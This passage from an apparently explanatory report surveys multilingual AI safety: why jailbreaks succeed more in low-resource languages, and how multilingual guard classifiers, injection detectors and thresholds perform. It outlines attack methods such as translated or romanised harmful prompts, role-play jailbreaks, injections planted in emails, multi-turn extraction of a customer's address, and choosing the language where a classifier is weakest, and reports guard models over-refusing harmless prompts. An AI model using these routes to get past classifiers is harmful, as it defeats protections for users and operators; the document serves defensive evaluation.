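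The success rates in Minionese probably overstate the danger, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for Yoruba was 100%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same model but counted only unsafe answers. It found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, and five to eight to the same prompts in each of five other languages, including Yoruba. The two studies used different prompts, but only Minionese would count a confused or useless reply as a successful attack.

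### The signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal direction reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they took the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one, and calculated:

retained share = (English difference · other language's difference) / (English difference · English difference) × 100%

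The dot stands for the dot product, which measures how much two lists of numbers point the same way. For Swahili in Llama, the two products were 4.73 and 17.32, so the retained share was about 27%. In almost every other combination of model and language, the share was below 10%. For Hausa in Qwen2.5 it was about 1%, and several values were negative, meaning the difference pointed partly the opposite way.

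These results support the idea that refusal training carries over badly to the four languages. But Oppong and colleagues measured internal activity, not answers, and a model could refuse through some other internal mechanism. The Swahili result also conflicts with Minionese, in which Swahili was unusually weak in all three models, including Llama. The two studies used different prompts and measured at different points in the text, so the geometry is not yet a reliable way to rank languages.

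### How well the evidence supports each cause

Differences in safety training plausibly explain much of the gap. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), one Qwen model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The last three languages normally use the Cyrillic alphabet, so script alone cannot explain the differences among them. But languages with little safety training usually have little ordinary training text as well. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that separating the two effects would require information about a model's training in each language and controlled comparisons. The studies described here do not provide such comparisons.

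A model that understands a language poorly can be less safe in that language or only appear safer. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages drew answers that were more harmful but less relevant. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. It also warns that a low rate of harmful answers may only mean that a model did not understand the prompts, and recommends reporting comprehension alongside safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and resisted most attacks in all three, so better comprehension does not necessarily make a model less safe.

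How well a model understands a language matters most when an attack is complicated. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), models refused long role-play attacks more often in several languages than in English, and one model's refusal rate was 41.1 percentage points higher in Bengali. When models did answer, their answers were less harmful outside English, probably because they followed the role play less competently. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) likewise found high-resource languages safer under plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

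The evidence on tokens is harder to interpret. In Minionese, prompts translated into Hindi succeeded 15% of the time on Llama, but 99% of the time after software romanised them. The language and meaning had not changed, so the script or the resulting tokens must have affected the response. However, some of the extra successes may be useless replies to text the model could not read. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so romanising it should have changed almost nothing, yet the success rate on Qwen fell from 90% to 0%. This drop is unexplained and may come from an error in preparing or scoring the prompts.

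Token limits can also distort measurements of safeguards. The study of role-play attacks cut off every answer at 768 tokens, so languages that need more tokens per sentence had more answers cut short, which made those answers look less harmful.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gap (τ), based on a correlation of about −0.10. But most of the translations were good. Native speakers rated 945 of them in Bengali, Chinese and Thai, and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. The figure could be very different for a collection with many more bad translations, so it does not rule out a large effect in a study of 78 low-resource languages.

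A few translation errors had large effects. An English prompt about how to hot-wire a car became, in Bengali, a question about how to warm one up. Versions of this prompt account for seven of the 15 largest gaps. They also distort the broader finding that gaps were especially large for physical crimes such as theft. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft averaged 4.02, but without these seven the average would be about 2.1, similar to that for discrimination. Mistranslation may not fully explain these gaps, because the Thai version also had a very large gap and was not among the poor translations.

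Cultural differences have the least direct support as a general cause. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. They did not examine prompts with small gaps in the same way, so it is unclear whether 12 is unusually many. Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations and versions adapted to local culture by native speakers produced very similar internal model activity. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), cultural adaptation made attacks more successful against Apertus-8B in all eight example languages, but less successful against three other leading models in most of those languages.

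Translated tests can miss local harms. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that translation preserves some kinds of harm almost intact but distorts or removes others. A test translated from English would also be unlikely to cover the toxic local products that a model recommended in Hausa.

### What the causes imply for defences

If a model recognises a harmful request in a given language but does not refuse it, refusal training in that language could help, as could a separate intent classifier. If the model does not understand the request, refusal training is less promising, and a classifier built on a similar model may have the same weakness. The developer could instead translate messages before checking them, choose a model that knows the language better, or not offer the language until such a model is available.

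To catch problems with tokens, developers should test the classifier and the output filter on each way that people write the language, including romanised text. Before retraining a model to close a gap, they should have native speakers check the test prompts, since a translation error may explain the gap. The same speakers should check any translated system prompt, and can also write examples of local harms that no English test contains.

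Because of the English reversal, developers cannot treat English as a safe baseline or rely on another model's ranking of languages. Each application needs its own measurements, in English as well as in the other languages.

The causes within the model all affect how it reads or answers text. Zero-trust execution avoids much of this problem for private data and purchases, because its checks give the same result in Khmer as in English. But it cannot judge whether medical advice in Khmer is dangerous, so the developer still needs language-specific hardening against harmful content.

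## How does an intent classifier handle many languages?

In a multilingual application, an intent classifier has to give the same label to messages with the same purpose, even if they have no words in common. Researchers have tried four main approaches: translating everything into English, training on a few languages and relying on the training to carry over to others, reading the main model's internal activity, and training on translated attacks.

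### From message to action

Most classifiers follow the same steps:

1. The classifier receives the new message, ideally with the earlier conversation.
2. A neural network turns the tokens of the text into one list of numbers, called an embedding. A list may hold 768 or 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings in any language.
3. A final layer calculates a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities.
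4. Software compares the probabilities with thresholds that the developer has chosen.
5. The application passes the message to the main model, blocks it, asks the user a question or sends it to a member of staff.

Suppose a Khmer message scores 1.0 for an ordinary request, 2.5 for data extraction and −0.5 for a jailbreak. The software raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 17.5%, 78.6% and 3.9%. If the developer has set the software to block messages at 90% and ask the user a question from 50%, it responds to this message with a question because the probability of data extraction is 78.6%.

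The check an application should use depends on who the attacker is. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that can ask the user to confirm before the model follows an instruction from a web page or another untrusted source. This makes sense when the user is the victim. An attacker who typed the message would confirm it, so the application should instead ask for something the attacker lacks, such as a login.

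### Harm, injection and task

A classifier may check whether a message asks for something harmful, whether it is an injection or an attempt to extract data, and whether it falls within the application's task. The results often differ, as these requests to the shop's chatbot show.

| Request | Harmful content? | Injection or extraction? | Outside the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a weapon | Yes | No | Yes |
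| The chatbot's hidden instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| A school essay | No | No | Yes |
| The address on another customer's order | No | Yes, but the wording may not show it | No |

Many published classifiers are guard models, which label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They mainly detect harmful content, so a shop that installs one has little protection against someone who politely asks for the system prompt. No text classifier can reliably catch the request in the last row, because whether it is legitimate depends on who sent it.

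Injection is hard to define by wording alone. Kang and colleagues give the example of an email in which a professor explains how to submit homework. It contains instructions, but a model summarising the email has no reason to follow them. Their defence therefore has the model list the instructions it intends to follow, traces each one to its source, and intervenes only if an instruction came from untrusted text.

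### Permitted and forbidden tasks

To keep a chatbot on task, a developer can list forbidden topics or describe the permitted ones. A forbidden list lets through anything the developer did not think of, while an allow-list blocks it. When the classifier understands a language poorly, a forbidden list tends to let in attacks that the classifier does not recognise, and an allow-list tends to turn customers away because the classifier does not recognise their ordinary requests.

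Singapore's Government Technology Agency has built a classifier of the second kind. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, argue that nobody can list every off-topic or unsafe prompt in advance. Their classifier reads the system prompt together with the user's message and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic, so the same classifier can serve a health chatbot and a tax chatbot. The researchers had no real users to learn from, so they generated more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages with GPT-4o and used a portion of them.

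Chua and colleagues tested two versions of their classifier on harmful prompts. The better one, trained only to spot off-topic messages, flagged 99% of the harmful prompts in one collection, 97% in another and 86% in a third, made for Singapore. But they paired each harmful prompt with a randomly chosen system prompt, so most had nothing to do with the chatbot's task. The classifier would be less help to a pharmacy chatbot facing dangerous questions about medicines, because those are on-topic. An allow-list is also of little use to a general assistant that may discuss anything.

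Each check took about 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics processor. The tests were mainly in English, so the results do not show that the method works in Khmer or Thai.

### Translating before classifying

A developer who already has a good English classifier can put a translator in front of it. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes such a system for 132 languages. The system first detects the language and sends English text straight to the classifier. A translation model, mBART-50, translates everything else into English, handling each part separately if the message mixes languages in a known attack style. The classifier, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, writes a few sentences of reasoning, then labels the text safe or unsafe and names the type of harm.

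The test used 500 English texts and their machine translations. In English, X-Guard caught 96% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe ones. In the other languages combined, it caught 65% and wrongly flagged 23%. All the texts were replies written by a language model, so the test is better evidence about checking a chatbot's answers than about checking customers' messages.

Upadhayay and Behzadan traced X-Guard's low scores in several languages to its translator, mBART-50, which they had trained to handle languages beyond its original 50. The added languages averaged 19 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how closely a translation matches a reference version, while the original ones averaged 40. But the amount of text available in a language is a poor predictor of X-Guard's accuracy. It labelled 85% of texts correctly in Hindi and only 70% in French.

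*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a broader study from Meta, gives more support for translating first. It tested the detection of abusive language in 17 languages, using text written and labelled by people. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. Translation had an advantage because there were more combinations to choose from, but it still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both approaches used the same classifier. It beat classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test in only three of seven languages.

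Translating first helped more for languages with more text and better translation, so it helps least where developers have the fewest alternatives. *Translate, then Detect* also found that general-purpose language models sometimes refuse to translate abusive text. If the application passes the refusal to the English classifier, the classifier receives a harmless sentence instead of the abusive one. Further training on translation greatly reduced these refusals. An application could also treat a refusal as a reason to block the message or send it to staff.

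Translation can remove the slang, politeness and double meanings that reveal what a message is for. It also adds delay, because the application must translate the whole message before classifying it. X-Guard then writes out its reasoning, which takes more time. Upadhayay and Behzadan do not report how much, but 150 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second would add three seconds to every message.

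### Transfer from 13 training languages

An encoder trained on text in many languages tends to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. If it learns to recognise harm in Hindi, some of that ability should therefore carry over to Nepali. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) used this effect to cover 100 languages with safety training in only 13.

They started from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder already trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. They translated a set of prompts into all of them, averaged the embeddings for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster they chose one or two languages with plenty of text, then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into those languages for training. Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Thai and Malay fell into a cluster whose training languages were Chinese and Vietnamese.

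Bansal and Mishra report results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, so a classifier with 64% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 71%. The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3% in English and between 82.6% and 86.3% in 11 languages that have little text available and were not in its safety training. In one experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9% in Assamese, almost as high as the 84.7% of a model trained on Assamese.

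These averages look better than they should because four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so flagging everything would score 100% on them. On one of the two sets that also include harmless prompts, CREST scored 78.1% in English and 68.6% in Thai. If half the prompts in that set are harmful, flagging everything would score 67%, only slightly below the Thai result.

CREST did worse on questions about local cultural norms, with an F1 of 56.8%. Bansal and Mishra labelled all of these questions harmful, so precision was 100% and the F1 implies that CREST caught only about 40% of them. By the same calculation, it caught about 86% of a set of harmful prompts that mix languages. That set has no harmless messages, so the result does not show how often CREST would block harmless messages from people who normally mix languages.

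CREST is fast because it is small and generates no text. Its larger version has about 560 million parameters, and Bansal and Mishra say it runs more than ten times faster than large guard models. Its main limitations are cultural knowledge and input length. CREST reads at most 512 tokens, and a language that needs more tokens per sentence reaches that limit sooner.

### Reading the main model's internal activity

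The main model has to process every message anyway, and a classifier can reuse that work. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for the layer of a model in which a sentence and its translation produce the most similar activity. They scored each layer as follows:

layer score = average similarity of sentences and their translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

The score subtracts the average similarity of unrelated sentences because a layer could give every sentence similar numbers, regardless of meaning. If true translations averaged 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.7, the layer would score only 0.1. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, layer 57 of 81 scored highest.

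OmniGuard averages that layer's activity over all the tokens in a prompt and feeds the result to a small neural network, which labels the prompt harmful or harmless. Verma and colleagues trained the network on translations of 2,800 English examples, and it averaged 86.2% accuracy across 53 natural languages. Accuracy depended on the choice of layer. In four tests of toxic text, layer 57 averaged 73.4%, while three other layers averaged between 59.1% and 68.3%.

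OmniGuard was less accurate on text people wrote in their own language than on translated text. It detected 93.8% of the prompts in MultiJail, the translated collection that Zhang and colleagues also used, but correctly labelled only 68.7% of Thai tweets and 73.1% of Ukrainian texts. The Thai and Ukrainian sets are also harder tests because they include harmless examples.

OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds, and the next fastest system took 4.85 seconds. These times seem to cover a whole set of 520 prompts, since Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, took 87 seconds. If so, the next fastest system needs about 0.009 seconds per prompt, and a customer would not notice that OmniGuard is faster. OmniGuard is faster than Llama Guard 3 by about 0.17 seconds per prompt, which is a more useful difference.

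The drawback is that OmniGuard depends on the main model. Developers who rent a model through a company's online service usually cannot see the internal activity that OmniGuard uses, and developers who change models have to train the classifier again. OmniGuard can stop the main model from replying to a message, but not from processing it. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OmniGuard may fail in any language that the main model does not understand. A separate classifier might still work in those languages.

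### Training on translated injections

X-Guard, CREST and OmniGuard screen for harmful content. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) trained a classifier to detect indirect prompt injections in English and Bangla. They machine-translated templates of planted instructions into Bangla and inserted them at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, articles and code. They tested the classifier on types of attack that were not in the training data.

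MIPIAD combines two detectors. One is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, adapted to classify text. The other uses TF-IDF, an older method that counts short sequences of characters and gives more weight to rare ones. The final probability is a weighted average:

p = α × p(language model) + (1 − α) × p(character counts)

Muhtadi and Tazwar chose the weight α using separate data before the final test. The combination had an F1 of 92.1%, against 89.4% for the language model alone, but the error rates changed much more than F1 did. According to their figures, the combination wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless texts, against about 53% for the language model, though it also caught fewer attacks (89%, against 98%).

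The F1 scores did not show this because about 71% of the test items were attacks. A classifier that flags every item in such a set gets an F1 of 83.3%, and one classifier in the comparison did flag every item.

Muhtadi and Tazwar then tested whether their classifier protected seven language models. The average success rate of attacks fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. This is a small improvement for a classifier that catches 89% of attacks, probably because the application only added a warning to the prompt when the classifier flagged a text, and still gave the text to the model. If the application had blocked flagged texts, and the missed attacks were no more effective than average, the success rate in English would have been about 3%. It would also have blocked about one harmless text in nine.

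MIPIAD doesn't generate text, so it should be much faster than X-Guard, but Muhtadi and Tazwar report no running times. It reads only 256 tokens at a time, less than a page, so it would have to check a long document in pieces. The Bangla attacks are all machine translations of English templates, so the results may not hold for attacks written by Bangla speakers.

### Messages with the same purpose

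IMDA calls the variety it wants in training data "functional equivalence". Two messages are functionally equivalent if their senders are trying to achieve the same thing, even if neither message is a translation of the other. A formal English request for another customer's address, a casual Malay one and a very polite Japanese one should all have the label "personal data request".

Machine translation does not produce this variety, because a translated message keeps the structure and tone of the original. A classifier trained only on translations would therefore learn from attacks like the formal Malay ones in IMDA's exercise, which worked less well than the colloquial ones. X-Guard, CREST, OmniGuard and MIPIAD all rely heavily on machine-translated training data.

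Harmless training examples need as much variety as the attacks. If every very polite Japanese message in the training data is an attack, the classifier may learn to flag politeness. Developers can prevent this by pairing each attack with a harmless message in the same style, such as an equally polite question about the customer's own address.

### Whole conversations

Suppose a user asks whether order 1183 has shipped, then which district it is going to, then which street. Each question could come from a customer waiting for a parcel, but together they extract an address. This is why IMDA wants the classifier to read the whole conversation. The input should include the chatbot's replies, since they show how much it has already revealed.

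Conversation history also prevents false alarms. "Yes, send me all of it" looks suspicious on its own but is harmless after the chatbot has offered to send the refund policy.

Long conversations can exceed a classifier's input limit, particularly in languages that use many tokens. If Khmer needs three times as many tokens as English, a 512-token limit holds only a third as much conversation in Khmer. A developer can split the conversation into overlapping pieces and classify each one, but may then miss an attack that spreads over several pieces. Keeping only the latest messages may also miss such an attack. A classifier with a longer input limit avoids this problem but is slower.

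### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the earlier example, the shop's Khmer classifier received 100 attacks among 100,000 messages. The table applies the same mix to two invented classifiers and to the error rates of X-Guard and MIPIAD.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger language (invented) | 95% | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
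| Weaker language (invented) | 70% | 8% | 70 | 7,992 | 0.9% |
| X-Guard, English | 96% | 1% | 96 | 999 | 8.8% |
| X-Guard, other languages | 65% | 23% | 65 | 22,977 | 0.3% |
| MIPIAD, English and Bangla | 89% | 11% | 89 | 10,989 | 0.8% |

About 21 of every 22 flagged messages are harmless in the stronger language, and about 114 of every 115 in the weaker one. The calculation for X-Guard and MIPIAD assumes their error rates would be the same on real messages, which is uncertain.

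A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% flags 1% of legitimate queries. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged queries that are legitimate. Muhtadi and Tazwar write that a 1% rate would flag the overwhelming majority of legitimate queries, but they probably mean that most of the flagged queries would be legitimate.

Low precision makes some responses to flagged messages impractical. If a staff member needs two minutes to review each message, the false alarms take about 67 hours in the stronger language and 266 in the weaker one. Blocking takes the operator little effort but turns away 8% of honest customers in the weaker language. Asking flagged customers to complete a quick login may be acceptable at that rate.

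Another option is to send flagged messages to a second, slower classifier. If it had the same error rates as the one for the stronger language and made its mistakes independently, 90 attacks and about 40 harmless messages would remain flagged. But two classifiers often make the same mistakes, especially if both were trained on similar translations, so the improvement would be smaller.

### A threshold for each language

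An attack probability of 70% may not mean the same thing in Khmer as in English. A classifier trained on little Khmer may assign higher attack probabilities to ordinary Khmer messages, so a single threshold for all languages would block more of them. IMDA advises calibrating applications separately for each language, which would include setting separate thresholds.

To set a threshold for a language, the developer collects harmless messages in that language and finds the score that only, say, 2% of them exceed. This takes a fairly large sample. If 20 of 1,000 harmless messages exceed the threshold, the true false positive rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. If 2 of 100 do, it could be from under 1% to 7%.

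Changing the threshold does not make the classifier better at telling attacks from harmless messages. In the invented weaker language, recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 8%. If the scores of attacks and of harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until only 2% of harmless messages exceed it would cut recall to about 45%. Lowering it enough to catch 95% of attacks would raise the false positive rate to about 39%. The developer has to choose between missing more attacks and giving worse service to customers who write in that language, because only a better classifier can reduce both problems.

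Separate thresholds also rely on correct language detection, which is difficult with romanised or mixed text. An attacker who knows several languages could pick the one in which the classifier has the lowest recall. A developer can limit the damage by giving the application fewer permissions in languages where the classifier is weak, for example by letting it explain the refund policy but leaving refunds to staff.

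## How well do multilingual classifiers work?

Most multilingual classifiers detect harmful requests fairly well in English, Chinese and the larger European languages. They do much worse in some other languages, such as Burmese, Hindi and Thai, where some classifiers miss most harmful messages and others flag most harmless ones. Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful content, and very little concerns whether classifiers recognise attempts to extract data.

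### PolyGuard and translated test data

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained three guard models to check prompts and replies in 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Swedish. Their training data held 1.91 million prompt-reply pairs. About three quarters were machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots in many languages. For the test, they translated a separate part of WildGuardMix into about 29,000 pairs.

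The best version, with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 87.1% on harmful requests across the 17 languages. The smallest, with 0.5 billion, scored 83.8%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0%. Kumar and colleagues give no scores for individual languages, so a classifier could do poorly in one language despite a high average.

PolyGuard also had an advantage over Llama Guard 3, because its training data and the test data came from the same English source. Kumar and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on different data, and their results show how large this advantage was.

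| Training data | PolyGuard's own test (F1) | Other multilingual tests (F1) | Unsafe texts caught in eight other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Real conversations only | 64.7% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8% | 74.9% | 81.3% |

Training on translations raised the score on the translated test by 20 points but did not improve scores on the other tests. When training and test data share a source, they share topics, sentence structures and labelling habits. A classifier can learn these and score well on the test without getting better at classifying customers' messages. The other multilingual tests also contain many translations, but from different sources, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage comes from translation itself.

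PolyGuard did worse on some texts that people wrote in their own language. The 7-billion-parameter version caught 97% of the unsafe texts in one collection of harmful questions, but only 65% of toxic Ukrainian texts and 46% of toxic Thai tweets. Part of the drop may be due to the different task, since a toxic tweet is not a request to a chatbot.

Small differences between classifiers mean little on tests like these, because people often disagree about what is harmful. Kumar and colleagues had three people label each text in a sample, and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

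### Missed harm and over-refusal in HaloGuard

An F1 score does not show which kind of mistake a classifier makes. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 report from Astroware AI, gives two error rates for each group of languages: missed harm, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier lets through, and over-refusal, its false positive rate.

HaloGuard checks prompts but not replies. Astroware trained it on about 1.2 million prompts in 46 languages, most of them written or translated by language models. Many harmful prompts had a harmless counterpart on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that HaloGuard would learn to classify prompts by their purpose rather than by alarming words.

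| Language group | Missed harm (0.8B) | Over-refusal (0.8B) | Missed harm (4B) | Over-refusal (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

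(0.8B and 4B are the two sizes of the model, in billions of parameters.)

Astroware does not say which test produced these figures, but it was almost certainly PolyGuard's. The overall averages match the 17 languages in that test if the Indic row is Hindi alone and the Southeast Asian row is Thai alone. The table therefore probably has no evidence about Tamil, Burmese or Vietnamese, although HaloGuard's training covered them.

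The smaller model's over-refusal is clearly worse than in English only for Hindi and Thai, where it flagged about two thirds of the harmless prompts. Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean are about level with the English row in the same table, and the European languages are better. The test includes adversarial examples, so ordinary questions about orders would probably cause fewer false alarms. Astroware concludes that every other group is far worse than English, but its English rate of 4.3% comes from a different set of benchmarks.

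### When the script alone looks unsafe

An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as probably harmful because Astroware had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages and left the harmless ones in English. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 harmful prompts in Thai and 10,000 harmless ones in English. The rule "Thai letters mean unsafe" labels every example correctly, so the classifier can fit this data without learning what Thai sentences mean. A test of only harmful Thai prompts would not expose the fault.

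As a remedy, Astroware translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart. The company says this only partly worked, and blames the remaining trouble in Indic and Southeast Asian languages on a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the training data in those groups. Its own figures do not support this explanation, since the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, yet results in those languages were about as good as in English. Script alone cannot explain the trouble either, because Chinese and Arabic also use non-Latin scripts.

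### Tests checked by Southeast Asian speakers

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested classifiers in English and seven other languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers wrote or approved all 13,830 prompts and 7,810 replies, which fall into three sets:

- The general set comes from English safety collections. Software translated it and native speakers corrected the result.
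- Native speakers wrote the second set about local subjects such as festivals and landmarks, with safe and unsafe prompts on each subject.
- The cultural set asks for content that may offend local norms, such as an article encouraging people to break a taboo. The researchers composed it in English and professionals translated it.

The researchers compared 20 models and four commercial services by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones, whatever threshold the developer chooses. A perfect ranking scores 100, while a random one scores about the percentage of items that are harmful, so scores are lower on tests with a smaller share of harmful items.

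On each set, scores in the seven Southeast Asian languages averaged 5.4 to 6.1 points lower than in English. Scores were lowest in Burmese and Tamil. The next table shows how some classifiers did on the general set at their usual thresholds. The shares of harm caught are calculated from the F1 scores and false positive rates that Tasawong and colleagues published.

| Classifier | English: harm caught | English: harmless flagged | Burmese: harm caught | Burmese: harmless flagged |
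|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 11% |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 92% | 33% | 76% | 34% |
| PolyGuard (0.5B) | 90% | 33% | 13% | 13% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| SEA-LION v4 (27B) | 95% | 41% | 97% | 70% |

The smallest PolyGuard model flagged harmful and harmless Burmese prompts at the same rate, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. Burmese is not one of PolyGuard's 17 languages. OpenAI's service flagged nothing. SEA-LION, one of the two models in IMDA's exercise, flagged most of the harmless prompts. It had no special training as a classifier and was only instructed to label each prompt.

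Some low scores come from a bad threshold. The smallest version of ShieldGemma, a guard model built on Google's Gemma, had an F1 of only 8.2% in Burmese, yet its AUPRC was 74.0, well above the 58 or so that random scores would give. It ranked the prompts fairly well but gave nearly all of them scores below the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues found that two guard models had their best F1 at a threshold of about 10% rather than the usual 50%. OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 58.3 in Burmese, no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

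Prompts written by native speakers were no harder to classify than translations. In the Southeast Asian languages, Llama Guard 3 scored 95.7 on the native-written set and 90.4 on the general set. X-Guard, which translates messages before classifying them, scored 86.1 on the native-written set and 80.7 on the general set. The native speakers' prompts were clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and mentioning a local festival did not lead the classifiers to mislabel them.

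Scores fell by about 36 points on the cultural set, as much in English as in the other languages. The classifiers seem to lack knowledge of local norms, whatever language a prompt is in. Part of the drop may come from the metric, however. Annotators found many of these prompts neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, and the researchers counted such prompts as safe, which left a smaller share of harmful ones. Thai annotators, for example, disagreed about whether criticising the royal family was acceptable, since insulting it is a crime in Thailand but criticising it is not.

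### Training on local culture

In *SEA-Guard*, the same team (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) then built a classifier for the region. They had language models write prompts and replies about 53 areas of local life, such as food, festivals and politics. The models wrote each prompt as an imagined resident of a particular country. A model labelled every example ten times, and the researchers combined the labels. Native speakers checked a sample and found that about 92% of the labels were correct. The final training set held 870,000 examples per language.

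The largest SEA-Guard model had an AUPRC of 61.7 on cultural prompts in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 47.6 for the multilingual guard model Qwen3Guard and 41.1 for PolyGuard. It also did slightly better than Qwen3Guard on the general set (93.6 against 91.0), although its training data was entirely about local culture. Its scores in the Southeast Asian languages differed by less than a point.

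These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested SEA-Guard on a benchmark they designed with the same idea of what counts as culturally harmful. The largest ShieldGemma, which had no such training but more than twice as many parameters, scored 59.4 on the same cultural prompts. SEA-Guard does not cover Khmer or Lao, two of the languages in IMDA's exercise, because Tasawong and colleagues had no test data for them.

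The SEA-Guard study also shows a limit to PolyGuard's training on translations. Although PolyGuard's training data drew on WildGuardMix, its score on a machine-translated version of that dataset fell from 97.3 in English to 80.8 in Southeast Asian languages. Thai was the only one of those Southeast Asian languages in its training data.

A simpler approach is to tell a general model to consider the norms of the relevant country. In SEA-SafeguardBench, this raised SEA-LION's score on cultural prompts by 7.3 points in Southeast Asian languages but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5. SEA-LION was trained on far more text from the region, so the instruction probably works only when the model's training already covered the norms.

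### Rules that differ between operators and countries

Many guard models check for a fixed list of harms, but an operator may need other rules. The Thai bank's chatbot that strayed into investment advice broke the bank's rules without producing harmful content in the usual sense. Newer benchmarks therefore give the classifier a written policy to apply. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) does this in ten African languages, using multi-turn conversations based on experts' questions about social and political life in African communities. It labels each reply by whether it breaks a given policy. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its policies from regional AI regulations in their original languages.

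A classifier that reads a policy can be sensitive to the policy's language as well as the message's. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai post that combines work by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, tested this with questions that asylum seekers might ask. Three language models answered 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three classifiers then judged all the answers, once with an English policy and once with a Farsi policy with the same meaning.

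Some classifiers judged answers differently when the language of the policy changed, which should have made no difference. Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of each model's 60 answers. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on 6 to 13. FlowJudge changed its score by two points on at most two answers, but it gave high scores to nearly everything, including Farsi answers that a human judge had marked down.

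An English policy usually brought Glider's scores closer to the human judge's, but it made GPT-5-nano less accurate on one model's English answers. The human found no violations in those answers, while GPT-5-nano reported 11 with the English policy and 3 with the Farsi one. The test was small and had only one human judge. The researchers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so they could not separate the effect of the policy's language from random variation.

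General safety rules can miss dangers specific to the user's situation. One example in the post is advising a political asylum seeker to contact their own country's embassy, which sounds helpful but could expose them to arrest or deportation.

### Checking replies after a jailbreak

Classifiers can also check what the main model has written. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two such defences on six models in ten languages, using plain harmful requests and two published kinds of jailbreak.

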